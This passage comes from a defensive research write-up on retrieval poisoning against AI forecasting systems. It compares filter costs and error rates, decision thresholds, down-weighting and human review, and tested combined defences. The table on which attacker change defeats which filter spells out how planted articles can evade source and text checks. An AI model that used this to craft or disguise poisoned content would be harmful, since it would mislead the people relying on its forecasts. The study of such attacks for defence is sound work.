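Some checks cost thousands of times more than others. Kumar and Sahaym timed several on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, for ten passages per question:

| Check | Time per question | Genuine passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | 0.4 milliseconds | 4% |
| RAGDefender | 19 milliseconds | 6% |
| TrustRAG's clustering stage | 0.1 seconds | 24% |
| High-perplexity filter | 0.5 seconds | 0.3% |
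| Contradictions between passages | 7.3 seconds | 42% |

The slowest check removed the most genuine text, so a slower check isn't necessarily a better filter. Looking up a domain's list status or history takes almost no computation, because the operator can store the result and reuse it for every article from that site. A fabrication judge needs a separate language model call for each article.

The operator should pay for an expensive check only when its result could change the decision. The four judges that Zhang and Stadie tested flagged 98% of invented articles and 46% of genuine ones. An alarm therefore raises the odds that an article is invented only 2.1-fold, while a pass multiplies them by 0.04. With a threshold of 10%, a judge can change the decision only if the probability that the article is invented is between about 5% and 74% before the check.

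The example article's 9% probability falls inside that range. If the judge's errors are independent of the other filters', an alarm raises the probability to 18% and a pass lowers it to 0.4%. A pass is evidence only that the story was not invented. The judge flags genuine articles with one altered fact about as often as unaltered ones, so for altered articles both ratios are close to 1 and the check does not help the operator detect them.

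### Keeping, removing, down-weighting or asking a person

The cost-based threshold assumes that the operator either keeps or removes an article. Giving it partial weight is often better. If losses grow with the square of the forecast error, the best weight is

w = (1 − p) / (1 − p + pR)

When R is 1, this is the probability that the article is genuine, as before. At the threshold, the best weight is always one half.

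An operator can also refer the article to a person. Suppose a review costs a fifth as much as a wrong removal and always reaches the right answer. For the article with a 9% chance of being planted and R = 9, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost, in wrong removals |
|---|---|
| Remove | 0.91 |
| Keep at full weight | 0.82 |
| Keep at 53% weight | 0.43 |
| Ask a person | 0.20 |

At this price, a review costs the least when the probability is between about 3% and 79%. Real reviewers make mistakes and take time, and for an automated system that makes thousands of forecasts a day, a review could easily cost more than it saves. An attacker could also keep reviewers busy by publishing many doubtful articles. Review makes most sense for a few important questions where one unconfirmed article would change the forecast a lot. For other questions, it is more practical to give partial weight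 to articles near the threshold.

### Which change defeats which filter

An attacker who knows the filters needs an article that passes all of them, so for each change the attacker could make, the operator should check which filters would still catch the article. Most of the last column below is inference, because researchers have rarely tested whether a change designed to evade one filter also evades the others.

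| Change by the attacker | Filters it defeats | Filters it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| False publisher name | Lists based on publisher names | Lists based on the fetched address, all text filters |
| Paid placement on an established, permitted site | Domain lists, reputation scores, publication history | Text filters, fabrication judge, duplicate detection |
| More random machine-written text | Low-perplexity filter | Source filters, fabrication judge |
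| Rewriting to hide machine authorship | Some machine-text detectors | Source filters, fabrication judge |
| One altered fact in a genuine article | Fabrication judge, probably the other text filters too | Source filters, comparison with the original |
| Different stories about one invented event | Duplicate detection based on wording | Source filters, fabrication judge, grouping by claim |

An attacker can sometimes defeat several filters with one change. A paid article on an old and respected site passes the domain list, the reputation score and the age check. A genuine article with one altered fact keeps its human wording, so it would probably pass a perplexity filter, a machine-text detector and the judge. The attacker therefore has to meet only about three separate conditions: the source has to look acceptable, the text has to look genuine, and enough reports have to appear independent.

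Filters that are easy to bypass separately can be harder to bypass together, because the changes that get past one can conflict with those that get past another. Lu and Zhang doubt that combinations help much, but their reason is only that each part is easy to bypass. Altered articles often get past the judge, but they reverse less than half as many opposed forecasts as invented articles do, and copies of them are easy to group. Different stories about an invented event avoid being grouped, but the judge catches nearly all of them. If the operator also requires established outlets, the attacker has to pay for several or wait for several to become established.

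Combining filters can also increase the share of genuine articles the operator loses. Suppose a system removes an article whenever any of three filters flags it, and the filters wrongly flag 5%, 9% and 34% of genuine articles. If their errors are independent, the system discards 43% of genuine articles. Even if the errors overlap completely, it discards 34%.

Losing that much news can weaken the defence. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, adding more genuine passages with the correct answer cut the basic PoisonedRAG attack's success rate from 62% to 11% without any filter. Defences that combined detection with other changes did better in the same benchmark than detection alone, but they gave only partial protection.

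### The combination tested on forecasters

Zhang and Stadie tested a fabrication judge together with split retrieval, which divides the archive into eight parts, makes one forecast from each and reports the median. A single article can therefore affect only one of the eight forecasts.

With the combined defence in place, four planted articles reversed 11% of decisions when the stories were invented and 7% when they were altered, close to the 9% that changed when the system was run again. Sixteen altered copies raised the rate to 18%. With no attack, the defence changed 29% of decisions, compared with 9% for a re-run, and discarded 39% of genuine passages.

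Only an operator who owns the archive can divide it this way. An operator who rents a web search could at most group the results by publisher and forecast from each group separately, which Zhang and Stadie didn't try. The sixteen-copy result comes from 42 questions, so the true reversal rate could be from about 8% to 29%.

Nobody has published a test of source and text filters together on a forecaster. Lu and Zhang tested an allowlist and a perplexity filter, but only separately. Zhang and Stadie left out allowlists, and they note that many allowlists would admit the paid newswires their attacker could use. A useful test would give the attacker a fixed budget of money and time, require every planted article to pass both kinds of filter, and measure both the reversal rate and the accuracy lost on days without an attack.
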